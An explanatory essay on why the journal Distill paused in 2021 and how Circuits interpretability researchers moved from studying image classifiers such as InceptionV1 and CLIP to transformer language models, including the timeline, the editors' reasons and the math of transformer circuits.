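# Distill's Hiatus and the Move of Circuits Researchers from Vision to Language Models

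## Vision interpretability up to 2020 and how to tell why a tool was dropped

Distill, an online machine learning journal built around interactive articles, paused publication in July 2021. Between March 2020 and April 2021 it published the Circuits thread, a series of nine articles in which researchers at OpenAI tried to work out how an image classifier computes its answers. During 2021 several of those researchers began working on language models at Anthropic, a company that former OpenAI staff had just founded. They left behind much of their work on image models: a half-mapped network, a method for making pictures of neurons, a software library, a website, and the habit of treating the single neuron as the unit of study. Some of these may have stopped working, while others may only have lost the people who maintained them or were interested in the results.

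### Neurons, weights and features

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture and returns a label such as "beagle". Engineers train it by showing it millions of examples and gradually adjusting its parameters until it gives the labels they want (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015, *Inceptionism*). The network is a stack of layers. The early layers respond to edges and corners, the middle ones to parts such as a door or a leaf, and the last few to whole objects. *Going Deeper With Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2015) introduced InceptionV1, Google's 2014 classifier, also called GoogLeNet, which has 22 layers. Distill put its size at around 10,000 distinct neurons, a large number but one that a group of people could hope to go through.

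InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which means that it applies the same small filters at every position of a picture. A filter that responds to a wheel in the left corner therefore responds to a wheel in the right corner too. Each filter counts as one neuron, however many positions it covers. (Usage varies: Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, call the whole filter a channel and keep "neuron" for the filter at a single position.)

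OpenAI's *Microscope* is a website with pictures of every neuron in several well-studied vision models. As an example of a claim that others should be able to check, OpenAI said that one network builds a car detector, neuron 447 in layer 4c, from a wheel detector and a window detector in layer 4b.

A weight is a number that sets how strongly one neuron's activity excites (if positive) or inhibits (if negative) another neuron. In a convolutional network, each weight also has a position, because a filter covers a small patch of the previous layer. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes the weights between two layers as a four-dimensional array, indexed by horizontal position, vertical position, input neuron and output neuron. Choosing one input neuron and one output neuron leaves a small grid of numbers that anyone can draw. The weights into the car neuron make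 it respond more strongly to windows in the upper part of the patch and to wheels in the lower part.

The arithmetic is short. The neuron multiplies each input by its weight, adds the products and a constant, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Suppose a window adds 2 to a neuron's score in the upper half and subtracts 1 in the lower half, while a wheel does the reverse. These numbers are made up, and there is no added constant. An upright car scores 4. The same car upside down scores −2, so the neuron does not activate.

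A feature is what a neuron tracks, in this case the presence of a car. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) uses the term more broadly, because neurons and features do not always match. In that paper, a feature corresponds to a direction in a layer, meaning a weighted combination of the layer's neurons, which is often just one neuron. One layer after the car detector, for example, InceptionV1 spreads its car feature over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs, which the paper calls superposition.

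### What the tools were for

Feature visualization generates a picture of what excites a neuron. It starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the image to make the neuron fire more strongly. Mordvintsev and colleagues showed why this is useful when they generated images of dumbbells from one network. The dumbbells came with muscular arms attached, because the network had not separated the object from the person lifting it.

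A saliency map marks the pixels in an image that most affected a model's output. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the field, saliency maps were the dominant way of explaining computer vision models around 2020, although several critical papers had already made researchers wary of them.

Circuits research studies the computation inside a model. A circuit is a set of features, such as those for windows, wheels and cars, together with the weights that connect them. An account of a circuit can be shown to be wrong, because someone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what happens when they edit the weights. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that Chris Olah, who led this work at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish it from saliency maps. The term now mostly refers to research on language models, but it began in a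 field where images were the default subject. At ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference, more than three times as many papers cited the main computer-vision conference as cited any conference on language processing.

### How a transformer differs

Current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token that might come next. After "Barack", for instance, "Obama" scores high. Each position in the text has its own list of numbers, and every layer adds its results to that list. Components called attention heads copy information from one position to another. MLP layers, which are made of ordinary neurons, sit between the attention layers and process each position separately.

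InceptionV1 has nothing like an attention head, which computes for each text which earlier words to draw on. InceptionV1's weights connect each neuron to fixed relative positions, so "window above wheel" means the same thing everywhere in every picture. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) concluded that transformers needed a rather different approach from the InceptionV1 work. Elhage and colleagues studied toy models with at most two layers and left out the MLP layers, partly because they had had much less success in understanding them. So the first transformer paper in this line of work set aside the part of the network that most resembles a vision model. That is some evidence of a technical obstacle, but difficulty understanding neurons in language models doesn't discredit results about neurons in image models.

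### Timeline, 2015 to 2021

- 18 June 2015: Mordvintsev, Olah (then an intern) and Tyka publish their Google post on *Inceptionism*. Google soon releases the code as DeepDream, and its hallucinatory pictures become a small art movement.
- 7 November 2017: *Feature Visualization* appears in Distill.
- 6 March 2018: Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) announces a Distill article of the same name, which ties pictures of neurons to a network's decisions. A floppy-ear detector, for example, raises the probability of "Labrador retriever". Google releases Lucid, its library for making such pictures, on the same day.
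- 2018: Olah begins trying to explain neurons by their weights.
- 10 March 2020: *Zoom In* opens the Circuits thread. Olah and the other authors now work at OpenAI, which puts Microscope online while the project is under way.
- May 2020: OpenAI introduces GPT-3, at that point the most powerful language model.
- 29 December 2020: OpenAI (2020) announces that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, is leaving, and that he and "a handful" of colleagues plan a new project. Olah leaves in the same period.
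- Beginning of 2021: Anthropic gives this as the date of its founding.
- 8 April 2021: Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Weight Banding*, publish the last article of the Circuits thread, on a striped pattern in the final layers of vision models.
- 28 May 2021: Anthropic (2021) launches in public with $124 million in funding and lists circuit-based interpretability among its team's earlier research.
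- 2 July 2021: Distill (2021) begins a hiatus of one year, "which may be extended indefinitely".
- 22 December 2021: Elhage and colleagues, with Olah as the corresponding author, publish the first transformer circuits paper from Anthropic.

The departures from OpenAI came about six months before Distill's hiatus, so the hiatus did not prompt the researchers to look for another subject. Distill's editors allowed existing threads to continue, and they attributed the hiatus to burnout and doubts about running a journal at all, without mentioning language models. The Circuits thread also didn't stop immediately, as *Visualizing Weights* and *Weight Banding* both came out after the departures.

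### Three causes of abandonment

In *Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail*, Coelho and Valente (2017) collected 154 answers from developers about why they had given up their projects, most by e-mail and some from the projects' own notices. In 30 cases a stronger competitor had appeared. Another 30 developers had lost interest, 27 had run out of time, 21 considered the project obsolete, and 16 blamed outdated underlying technology. For research tools, these reasons reduce to three causes.

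Technical obsolescence means that a tool cannot be applied to newer models, gives wrong readings, or does its task worse than a rival. Loss of maintenance means that the idea is sound, but nobody keeps the software or service running. Loss of attention means that the tool still works, but its users have turned to other models or questions.

The survey's categories do not match these neatly. Coelho and Valente counted "lack of time" only where the developer still cared about the project, which is purely a loss of maintenance. Their "obsolete" group is more mixed. One developer had written a stopgap for old operating systems that nobody needed any longer. Another no longer had a use for the code at work, which is closer to a change of interest than to a defect. A former user who calls a tool obsolete therefore reveals very little about why it was dropped. A lack of updates is also weak evidence.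 Seventeen developers considered their projects finished, and of the 118 who replied by e-mail, 17 denied having stopped maintenance, even though their public code had not changed for a year.

Three questions help to separate the causes.

| Cause | Did the tool fail before its users left? | Does it work when someone ports it? | Did something better replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical obsolescence | Yes | No, or only on the old models | Often |
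| Loss of maintenance | No, it broke after upkeep stopped | Yes, once someone does the repairs | Not necessarily |
| Loss of attention | No | Yes | No, its users took up a different job |

The order of events is the easiest thing to check. Coelho and Valente checked it for 12 projects whose notices cited a competitor as the reason, and in every case the competitor had appeared before the developers declared the project unmaintained. This check can only rule out an explanation, not confirm it. One of the 12, a library called node.io, was declared unmaintained four years after its competitor appeared, long enough that other causes could have arisen.

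Porting a tool to new software while keeping the old model tests whether the problem was in the code, whereas porting it to a new kind of model tests the method. *Visualizing Weights* includes a small example of the first test. Olah wrote its accompanying notebook for Lucid, which runs on Google's TensorFlow library. Ben Egan and Swee Kiat Lim wrote another for the rival library PyTorch, so techniques that run in both remain usable if either library is abandoned.

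Porting code to another library has also become much easier. *XStack*, a benchmark from November 2026, gives AI agents a working PyTorch repository to rebuild in JAX, on a different type of chip, until an original experiment reaches its published result. The strongest agent succeeded with 15 of 20 repositories. In 2021 a missing port might have meant only that nobody could spare the weeks, but by late 2026 it more strongly suggests a lack of interest. That inference is still far from safe, since even the strongest agent failed on five repositories.

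If newcomers take over an abandoned project and keep it going, that is the best evidence that upkeep was the problem. In *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019) followed 1,932 popular projects and found that core developers had abandoned 315 of them. New developers took over 128 of those and kept them going. When nobody takes over, the cause is harder to identify, because people may lack the skill or time, or nobody may want the result.

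Replacement is the sign most open to misreading, because people can leave software for reasons unrelated to a better idea. *Characterizing Deep Learning Package Supply Chains in PyPI* (2023) covers packages that stopped depending on TensorFlow or PyTorch. Of 83 that dropped TensorFlow, 38 did so because of dependency problems, mainly conflicts among TensorFlow's own packages, and 27 to improve how they worked. Of the 44 that dropped PyTorch, 13 did so because of dependency problems and 24 to improve how they worked.

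A tool can also replace another because of circumstances rather than merit. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) adds that once a class of methods becomes fashionable, more people tune and adapt it, its results improve, and the community mistakes its popularity for superiority. A replacement may therefore be better today because users had already left the older tool.

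One cause can lead to another. If researchers move to language models, nobody updates the vision library, and after a few years it no longer installs. A student who tries it then finds a broken program and concludes that the method is dead. By then all three causes are present, but the researchers' move started the other two. The same three questions apply to the journal, the team, the study of InceptionV1, feature visualization, the two pieces of software and the single neuron as a unit of analysis, though what counts as "working" depends on the case. A journal works if it can still review and publish articles, and a unit of analysis works if it still gives true explanations.

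## The Distill journal and its 2021 hiatus

Distill went on hiatus in 2021 because its editors were exhausted and no longer believed in the idea behind the journal. A turn to language models could not make it obsolete, because it covered all kinds of machine learning. The oldest article on its front page, for example, explains attention, the mechanism that transformers depend on.

### The founding theory

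Chris Olah and Shan Carter, both then at Google Brain, launched Distill on 20 March 2017. They had already published several articles informally, the first in September 2016. The articles were web pages rather than PDFs, and many had interactive diagrams. In an article on t-SNE, a method for drawing complicated data on a flat page, readers can adjust the settings and watch the picture change.

In their launch post, *Distill*, Carter and Olah (2017) argued that work of this kind did not count as a "real academic contribution" because no research venue existed to publish it, so the people who made it missed out on the support that academics get for ordinary papers. They intended the peer-reviewed journal to correct that. Nielsen (2017), a member of the journal's steering committee, wrote in a post also titled *Distill* that the journal had a serial number and was registered with CrossRef, which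 issues permanent identifiers for articles. Google Scholar would list the articles, which would help authors get academic credit.

On his blog, colah (2017), Olah wrote that readers had opened his explanatory articles more than two million times, yet the work had often felt illegitimate next to research. He wanted a venue that didn't belong to any one person or company. He argued that a personal blog gives most of the credit to its owner, and a company's blog excludes outside collaborators.

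Google announced Distill in collaboration with OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research, the research arm of the start-up investor Y Combinator. Andrej Karpathy of OpenAI (Brockman and Karpathy, 2017) and Shakir Mohamed of DeepMind (Mohamed and King, 2017) joined its steering committee. Donors also gave money, but it went to a prize for clear explanations, wherever they were published. Distill put the prize's endowment at $125,000, enough for twelve awards of $10,000. Olah gave $25,000, the foundation Open Philanthropy gave another $25,000 (Open Philanthropy, *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning*), and the rest came from DeepMind, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jeff Dean of Google. The prize was legally separate from the journal, whose editors worked unpaid.

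### Overwork and conflicts of interest in 2018

In an August 2018 editorial, Distill (2018) reported that it had already drawn more than a million unique readers and averaged 23 citations per paper, but it had published only 12 papers. Most researchers could not design an interactive article, so the editors helped them rewrite and redraw their submissions. This could take 20 to 80 hours per article, on top of the editors' regular jobs. The editors described themselves as "severely over-capacity" and admitted that some authors had received slow, indecisive reviews. The judges had also not yet picked a winner for the prize, which had drawn 59 submissions, some of them lecture series many hours long.

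Two months earlier, Kent Anderson, a former publishing executive, had attacked the journal on other grounds in *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* (2018), a post on the academic publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen. Of Distill's 26 authors, Anderson counted 21 who worked for Google and 12 who had been editors of the journal. The second figure is misleading because it counts three people once for each article they wrote: Olah six times, Carter five times and Arvind Satyanarayan once. Anderson's other points are harder to dismiss. Google owned the web domain, and Anderson could find no sign that the "independent organization" described in the launch post existed as a legal entity. Downes, a blogger who thought Distill fascinating, replied that The Scholarly Kitchen mostly defends publishing companies, and that Anderson was really bothered by how seriously people already took Distill.

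The editors tried to fix the journal's problems by dropping the policy of mentoring authors and setting up a procedure for bringing in an outside "acting editor" whenever one of them had a conflict of interest. They also recruited Satyanarayan as an editor and planned to recruit more.

Output rose after that. Distill's *Information for Archivists & Librarians* lists three issues in 2018, six in 2019 and ten in 2020, with one issue for each month in which something appeared. Some of the increase came from "threads", collections of short articles on one topic, such as the Circuits thread. Distill was at its busiest in the year before it closed, so a shortage of articles can't explain the closure.

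### The reasons the editors gave

In its statement of 2 July 2021, Distill first withdrew its founding theory. The editors now thought that open-minded institutions would value a good article wherever it appeared and that conservative ones would not be swayed by an unusual new journal, so Distill could change the judgement of few institutions. They also thought they had misjudged why interactive articles were rare, and that the lack of a place to publish mattered less than the enormous effort involved and the need for someone who is both a scientist and a designer.

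The editors offered no data for either claim, such as cases where a Distill article had or hadn't counted towards a promotion. Oderinwale (2025), in *Distilling Research at Scale*, gives academic incentives more weight, arguing that busy academics avoid work that doesn't help their careers, so a journal like Distill mainly attracts researchers outside universities. But Oderinwale also notes that each article needed a visualization expert, a web developer and a subject specialist. The two views are compatible, because if an interactive article takes several times the labour of a normal paper but earns the same credit, few people who weren't already keen will write one for the credit.

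The editors called mentoring the largest part of their work behind the scenes. They had spent more than 50 hours improving the diagrams and prose on some early articles. They later cut back, but three years after formally giving up mentoring, they still had to put significant work into every article. Their help often came too late, after the author had settled the article's basic shape. An editor who had spent weeks championing an author might then have to reject the article. Some authors offered their editor co-authorship, which would have been a fair reward for the hours, but an editor who accepted could no longer judge the article independently.

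The editors' own articles raised a similar difficulty. Few people make interactive articles, and a fair share of them were Distill editors. Critics saw it as corrupt for the journal to publish its editors' work, even when someone at arm's length made the decision. In response, the editors held back several of their own articles that they believed readers would have valued. They concluded that the journal format was at fault, because it made publishing these articles look self-serving when they considered it a public service.

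The editors had also come to doubt the way journals run peer review. They argued that for every paper whose errors could harm the public, thousands of others are read by only a handful of specialists, who also have to review them. They would have preferred to concentrate the effort on important or disputed papers. Distill had done something like this in 2019, when it published six comments on a disputed paper about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model, along with the original authors' replies. The editors found that people would put orders of magnitude more energy into a review they thought mattered.

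Meanwhile, Distill's ordinary review process had become slow, and the editors were no longer sure it was worth the wait. They also worried that Distill's existence might be discouraging someone else from starting a better version.

Several volunteers had burned out, which led the editors to blame the journal's structure as well as the people in it. They named two risk factors for burnout. One was conflicting goals, such as wanting to write beautiful articles while running an independent venue. The other was a standard so high that they constantly felt they were falling short.

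### Why nobody took over

The editors considered finding successors but decided against it. They wrote that much of Distill's value came from showing "a weird and idiosyncratic vision" of publishing, and that they would rather preserve it as it was than see others dilute it.

The refusal fits badly with their worry about standing in other people's way, because a journal on indefinite hiatus still keeps its name, readers and reputation. It also makes it harder to tell why Distill closed, since nobody had the chance to revive it and show that it had only lacked upkeep.

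They could have started a rival journal, though. Distill's template, the code that handles an article's layout, citations and footnotes, was free for anyone to use, and the editors said they would love to see others build on it. Nearly four years later, Oderinwale still saw no successor. Since a new venue would have been easy to set up, this modestly supports the editors' view that the hard part was finding people willing to put tens of hours into each of someone else's articles.

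### Did the move to language models cause the hiatus?

The editors didn't mention language models or Anthropic in their statement. They published it as Distill's editorial team, without naming anyone's employer, and credited Olah, Nick Cammarata, Sam Greydanus and Janelle Tam with drafting it. Olah was already at Anthropic by then, so readers might naturally suspect that the new company was the real reason for the closure.

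The departures from OpenAI came before Distill's hiatus, so the hiatus did not push the Circuits researchers towards language models. In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues described their account of transformers as the product of conversations and experiments "over the last year", so that work began around the start of 2021, also before the hiatus. The Circuits thread could still have continued in Distill after July, but no new article followed.

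It is harder to tell whether the move to language models caused the hiatus, but it can't have caused the overwork, the slow reviews or the editors' double role as mentor and judge. The editors had described these problems in August 2018, almost two years before OpenAI introduced GPT-3 and more than two years before the departures from OpenAI. In 2021 they thanked the people who had helped them as they struggled with the decision "over the last few years".

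Starting a company may still have affected the timing, since it leaves little room for unpaid editing. The Circuits group had also become Distill's main source of papers. ML Anthology's *Distill 2021* lists ten papers for the journal's last year. Five were Circuits articles, and a sixth, on neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, came from mostly the same people. When that group broke up, Distill stood to lose many of its authors as well as some of an editor's time. All of this is inference from the dates and bylines.

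The documented evidence suggests that Distill went on hiatus mainly for lack of maintenance. The editors also considered the journal somewhat obsolete, because they had come to think that self-publication did the job better. It is plausible that a shift of interest to language models contributed, but nobody involved in the decision said so on record at the time.

### After July 2021

The hiatus did not apply to papers already under review, and the journal's last two articles appeared after it began, on 2 September 2021. They were *A Gentle Introduction to Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling, Reif and colleagues, 2021) and *Understanding Convolutions on Graphs* (Daigavane, Ravindran and Aggarwal, 2021). Both are about graph neural networks, which handle data made of linked items, such as molecules or social networks.

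The hiatus was planned to last a year, until July 2022, but it continues in 2026. Distill's home page now describes it as a journal "which operated 2016-2021", and the page for authors carries a notice that it no longer accepts submissions. The articles remain online. The Internet Archive keeps copies, and the licence allows any library to do the same.

The editors recommended that future authors publish their articles on one-off websites or submit them to a venue such as VISxAI, a workshop for interactive explanations of AI. They gave David Ha as an example to follow. He and various collaborators had already used the Distill template to publish articles independently, including one on "world models", in which an AI system learns a simulation of its surroundings. An article on its own site doesn't appear to belong to one author or employer, and unlike a PDF, it can include interactive diagrams.

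### The Transformer Circuits Thread

Olah's new group also published its own work. On 22 December 2021 it opened the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of web articles by Anthropic's researchers, with the paper by Elhage and colleagues. The name and format come from Distill. Some articles include comments and replications from other researchers, a practice that Elhage and colleagues credited to Distill's Circuits thread and its experiment with discussion articles.

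The group's reasons for not using Distill are not documented. The journal was closed to new submissions by then, although its offer to existing threads might have allowed the group to publish there. Olah and the other editors had also just recommended self-publication, which avoided the old problem of authors being accused of favouring themselves in the journal.

When the Circuits group moved from Distill to its own site, it lost less outside review than a move from a journal to a company website might suggest. Under Distill's rules for ordinary articles, an editor recruited external reviewers, their review took roughly one to three months, and the exchange became public with the article. Readers could raise objections afterwards, and a serious one that the author ignored might be displayed in the margin. The Circuits thread had looser rules. Its earlier authors decided which new articles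 to admit, and an uninvolved editor stepped in only when they disagreed. The group did lose this outside editor, who had the power to settle disputes.

In the first paper under the new system, Elhage and colleagues thanked five outside correspondents whose detailed feedback "exceeded anything one might reasonably hope for". This fits the Distill editors' view that colleagues whom an author asks directly are quicker and more constructive than reviewers whom a journal assigns. The paper's comment section has only two entries, both by Olah, one of its authors. One surveys later research, and the other corrects a mistake. A bug in the group's own software had distorted a diagram of how attention heads in one layer build on those in the layer before, making the model look simpler than it was. The group published the faulty and corrected diagrams side by side. Journal reviewers would probably have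 missed the error too, since it lay in the code for an algebraic shortcut and the wrong diagram looked plausible.

Self-publication also let the group share results earlier. In 2018 Distill's editors had worried that their high standards led authors to hold back early findings. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) collects such findings, including minor points that the team never expected to turn into a paper. The team asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Specialists benefit because they hear about ideas months sooner and know how much to trust them. Other readers have no reviewer to tell them which findings are reliable.

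The loss of neutrality was greater. The first paper lists 25 authors, all affiliated with Anthropic. The Transformer Circuits Thread has its own website, as Distill's editors had advised, but it remains one company's series. In 2017 Olah objected to company blogs because they leave out collaborators from elsewhere. Ha's one-off sites avoided this problem by giving each article its own address, whereas a researcher from another laboratory who published in the thread would be contributing to Anthropic's series.

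Outsiders had been closer to the work at Distill. The Circuits thread ran through an open channel on the journal's Slack, a group-chat service, where anyone could propose an article, follow the discussion or ask for a small project to start on. Anthropic's group instead released exercises, a free software library for interactive diagrams and a series of videos with its first paper. One reader who had watched all the videos recommended them as a way into the research in a forum post called *Transformer Circuits*. A member of the group replied that the paper covered only about the first half of the videos and that a second paper was on its way, so the later videos showed results the group had not yet written up. Outsiders could learn a lot from this teaching material, but it didn't let them take part as the Slack channel had. The April 2024 update did invite readers to join the work by listing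 job openings.

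## OpenAI's interpretability team and where its members went

Distill credits nine people with the Circuits thread, and only one of them, Chris Olah, appears to have joined Anthropic in 2021. Four others still worked at OpenAI in March of that year, three months after Olah left. Olah began working on language models at Anthropic, and at least two of the four later did so at OpenAI.

### From Google to OpenAI, then to Anthropic

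Olah spent about two years at OpenAI between Google and Anthropic, and his group wrote most of the Circuits thread in that period. In the August 2021 podcast interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, 80,000 Hours host Rob Wiblin says that Olah spent four years at Google Brain and then led OpenAI's interpretability team until December 2020. Wiblin doesn't date the move to OpenAI, but it must have come in 2018 or early 2019. Olah was still at Google when the company released Lucid in March 2018, and the Distill article *Activation Atlas* lists OpenAI as his employer in March 2019.

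The second move began in December 2020. In its announcement OpenAI named only Dario Amodei, who had helped build the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. Commenters on a forum post, *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, used tweets, LinkedIn profiles and second-hand reports to work out who else was leaving. Olah and Jack Clark had announced their own departures, and the commenters added Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan, Ben Mann, Nicholas Joseph, Amanda Askell and Daniela Amodei. Such evidence could easily be wrong, but a year later everyone on that list except Daniela Amodei was an author of Anthropic's first transformer paper, which thanked her in its acknowledgements.

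Olah had left with people who built language models, including Brown, GPT-3's lead author. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei recalled that the founders made mechanistic interpretability central to Anthropic and "crucially, focused it on LLM's" (large language models). They chose to study language models first, then developed the mathematics for it during 2021. Amodei was writing as chief executive, when the company's business was language models, but his recollection fits the dates. He also describes the earlier vision work as a success and does not suggest that a failure there prompted the change.

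### Where the nine went

The byline of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, published on 4 March 2021, is the best record of the team just after the split. The paper examines CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions. The byline lists Gabriel Goh, Nick Cammarata, Chelsea Voss and Michael Petrov at OpenAI and Shan Carter at Observable, a data-visualization company. It gives no employer for Olah or Ludwig Schubert.

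| Circuits author | Next documented employer | Research subject there | Role in the December 2021 transformer paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Cammarata | OpenAI (stayed) | CLIP, then neurons in language models | Thanked |
| Shan Carter | Observable | Unknown | None |
| Ben Egan | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Gabriel Goh | OpenAI (stayed) | CLIP, then neurons in language models | Thanked |
| Swee Kiat Lim | Unknown | Unknown | None |
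| Chris Olah | Anthropic | Transformer language models | Author |
| Michael Petrov | OpenAI (stayed) | CLIP, later GPT-4 | None |
| Ludwig Schubert | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Chelsea Voss | OpenAI (stayed) | CLIP, later GPT-4 | Thanked |

Egan and Lim may never have worked at OpenAI, since the thread was open to outsiders. Carter later rejoined Olah and co-wrote Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), a paper on language models.

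Olah is the only person credited on both the Circuits thread, which has nine authors, and "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits," which has 25. The interpretability team was smaller than the longer list suggests. "A Mathematical Framework" credits its theoretical framework mainly to Nelson Elhage, Catherine Olsson, Neel Nanda and Olah, and many of the others trained the models, ran the computing cluster or commented on drafts. Anthropic had hired a new group around Olah, who had led the old one, and most of the people experienced in analyzing the inner workings of image models were elsewhere.

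### The multimodal neurons study

The CLIP paper was the old team's last large result on vision. Seven of the nine Circuits authors, led by Goh, worked on it with Alec Radford, who had developed CLIP. CLIP is trained to match images with their captions in batches. Anyone can then use it as a classifier by writing the possible labels as captions. The part of CLIP that processes images was a ResNet, a convolutional network, so the team could study it much as they had studied InceptionV1.

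Petrov collected the images that most strongly activated each neuron. In these images, he and Goh found evidence of a neuron for Spider-Man, which responded to pictures and drawings of the character and to an image of his written name. Neuroscientists had reported similar neurons in people, including one that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry and to her name, and Cammarata framed the article around this comparison.

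Olah told 80,000 Hours that CLIP's early layers looked much like those of other vision models, while the last layers held neurons more abstract than any the team had seen. One neuron responded to the colour yellow and to the words "yellow", "lemon" and "banana". Another responded to alarm clocks, early times of day and pancakes. About 5% of the last layer concerned geography, which Olah said he would not have guessed "in a hundred years". CLIP also had neurons for pregnancy, religion, age and almost every other trait that American discrimination law protects. A researcher who tested CLIP only for commonly studied biases could have missed several of these.

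The team also looked beyond the images that activated each neuron most strongly. Cammarata labelled more than 1,500 pictures to estimate what an image was likely to contain at each level of a neuron's activation. Some neurons responded to different things at medium and strong activation, so a picture that activates such a neuron as strongly as possible can leave out part of what it does.

If a model has a neuron that responds to writing, text may be an easy way to fool it. When someone put a note reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified it as an iPod. Voss confirmed that such attacks worked and found ordinary photographs in which existing text caused the same mistake. Olah valued the result because it turned a claim about neurons into a prediction about behaviour. The result is slightly weaker evidence for interpretability than that implies, because Radford had already noticed that CLIP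 was learning to read. According to the contributions listed by Goh and colleagues, Radford proposed the attacks after the team discovered that CLIP was using text to classify images. The neurons helped explain the weakness, but researchers might have found it without them.

The study was a good test of the vision tools, because a method built around a 2014 classifier produced surprising findings about CLIP, which OpenAI had only just released. Goh developed new versions of feature visualization for the study and, with Petrov, loaded CLIP into Microscope. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) reports similar neurons outside convolutional networks, in transformers that had learned from text alone before researchers gave them images. Changing the activity of those neurons could remove a concept from the model's caption.

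### Olah's reasons for working on large models

In the interview, Olah gave a general argument for doing safety research at a company that trains large models. He thought such models were more or less inevitable and differed in kind from small ones. His example was a language model that gives a false answer to a question but the right answer when the question is worded differently. Researchers cannot study this in a small model that struggles to write a coherent sentence.

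If the important problems appear only in large models, safety researchers need access to those models. Olah estimated that researchers not involved in training the models would get access one to three years late. The delay might be a year, or even six months, at a company that trains large models but keeps its safety researchers apart from the training effort. It would be longest at a university laboratory with a couple of graphics processors and nobody experienced in training models of even moderate size. The delay arose partly because large models are expensive to run and need special software, and because the people who know how to use them work for the companies that build them. Olah said that safety research "playing catch-up is a losing game" and that it was therefore better to build large models and study them in the same organisation.

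Wiblin objected that another company training large models might speed up a dangerous technology. Olah agreed that encouraging a race was a real worry, but thought the gain in safety research would outweigh it. He supposed that one laboratory spends 5% of its effort on safety and another 50%, and that safety work on the largest models is 20 times as effective as work without them. With numbers like these, the gain in effectiveness matters more than the tenfold difference in effort. He added that people who think large models are too dangerous to build should also want this research, because only strong evidence of danger would persuade governments to stop their development.

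Most of the argument depends on that multiplier, which Olah supported with two examples. One was earlier research on learning from human preferences, and the other was the CLIP study, which he said "wouldn't have been possible" without access to state-of-the-art models. But the CLIP result was about vision, so it supports working close to the newest models without giving a reason to prefer text to images. Language entered the argument because the largest models in 2021 happened to be language models. Olah said they had hundreds of billions of parameters, while the largest circuit his group had carefully understood had about 50,000.

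Olah praised the vision tools, calling Microscope "wonderful" and feature visualization "very effective", and he recommended starting with the Circuits thread. Asked about promising directions, he said that one could go in a million of them and find something new in each, though progress on language models might have a higher impact than most. He was choosing between subjects he considered good, which points to loss of attention rather than fault with the tools, at least in Olah's case.

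When Wiblin asked in the interview whether researchers with small budgets could still contribute, Olah answered that interpretability doesn't require training large models, because one organisation can train a model and many people can then study it, as outsiders had done with InceptionV1. But this would work for large language models only if their owners released them, and Olah was unsure how they could do so safely.

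### What he expected to find in language models

Olah had switched to language models "very recently" when he gave the interview, and he called himself an amateur in the area. When Wiblin asked whether circuit analysis would carry over from images, Olah said he saw no fundamental reason why it shouldn't. His group had already reverse-engineered a couple of simple circuits in language models, which he said "actually seems quite easy".

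He expected the MLP layers of a transformer to contain features in their neurons, as vision models do. He thought the group would have to adapt its framework to include the attention heads.

### A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits

Elhage and colleagues wrote their toy models, which have attention layers but no MLP layers, as equations. Their central step was to multiply out each model's matrices, which turns a stack of layers into a sum of separate paths from input tokens to output scores.

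In a transformer with no layers, a matrix E turns the current token into a list of numbers, and a matrix U turns that list into a score for every possible next token. The product UE can only represent which tokens tend to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

One layer of attention adds a term for each head. If xₙ is the current token and xⱼ is a token at position j, no later than the current one, the scores are:

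scores = UExₙ + Σₕ Σⱼ aₕⱼ · UMₕExⱼ

Here aₕⱼ is the share of head h's attention that goes to position j, and Mₕ is the matrix that determines what the head copies from there. The model finds the shares by computing xₙᵀEᵀQₕExⱼ for every position j and converting the results into positive numbers that add up to one. Qₕ is a second matrix belonging to the head.

Two large tables therefore describe each head. The first, EᵀQₕE, which Elhage and colleagues call the QK circuit, shows how strongly the head attends from any token to any other. The second, UMₕE, which they call the OV circuit, shows how attending to a token changes the score of every possible next token. Together, the tables describe patterns of the form "A … B C", in which an earlier token A and the current token B make C more likely. Elhage and colleagues call these patterns skip-trigrams.

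The two tables explain one kind of mistake. A head that raises the score of "mind" after "keep … in", and of "bay" after "keep … at", must also raise "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the head gives half its attention to "keep" whether the current token is "in" or "at", and that full attention to "keep" would add 4 to the scores of both "mind" and "bay". Both words then gain 2 in both phrases, because the second table doesn't depend on the current token. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors by reading the tables.

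By the paper's measure, 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model copied to a significant degree, meaning that they raised the score of whatever token they attended to. The measure uses the eigenvalues of UMₕE, where a positive eigenvalue marks a combination of tokens that raises its own score. The paper treats positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying but not proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the scores of some tokens it ought to copy.

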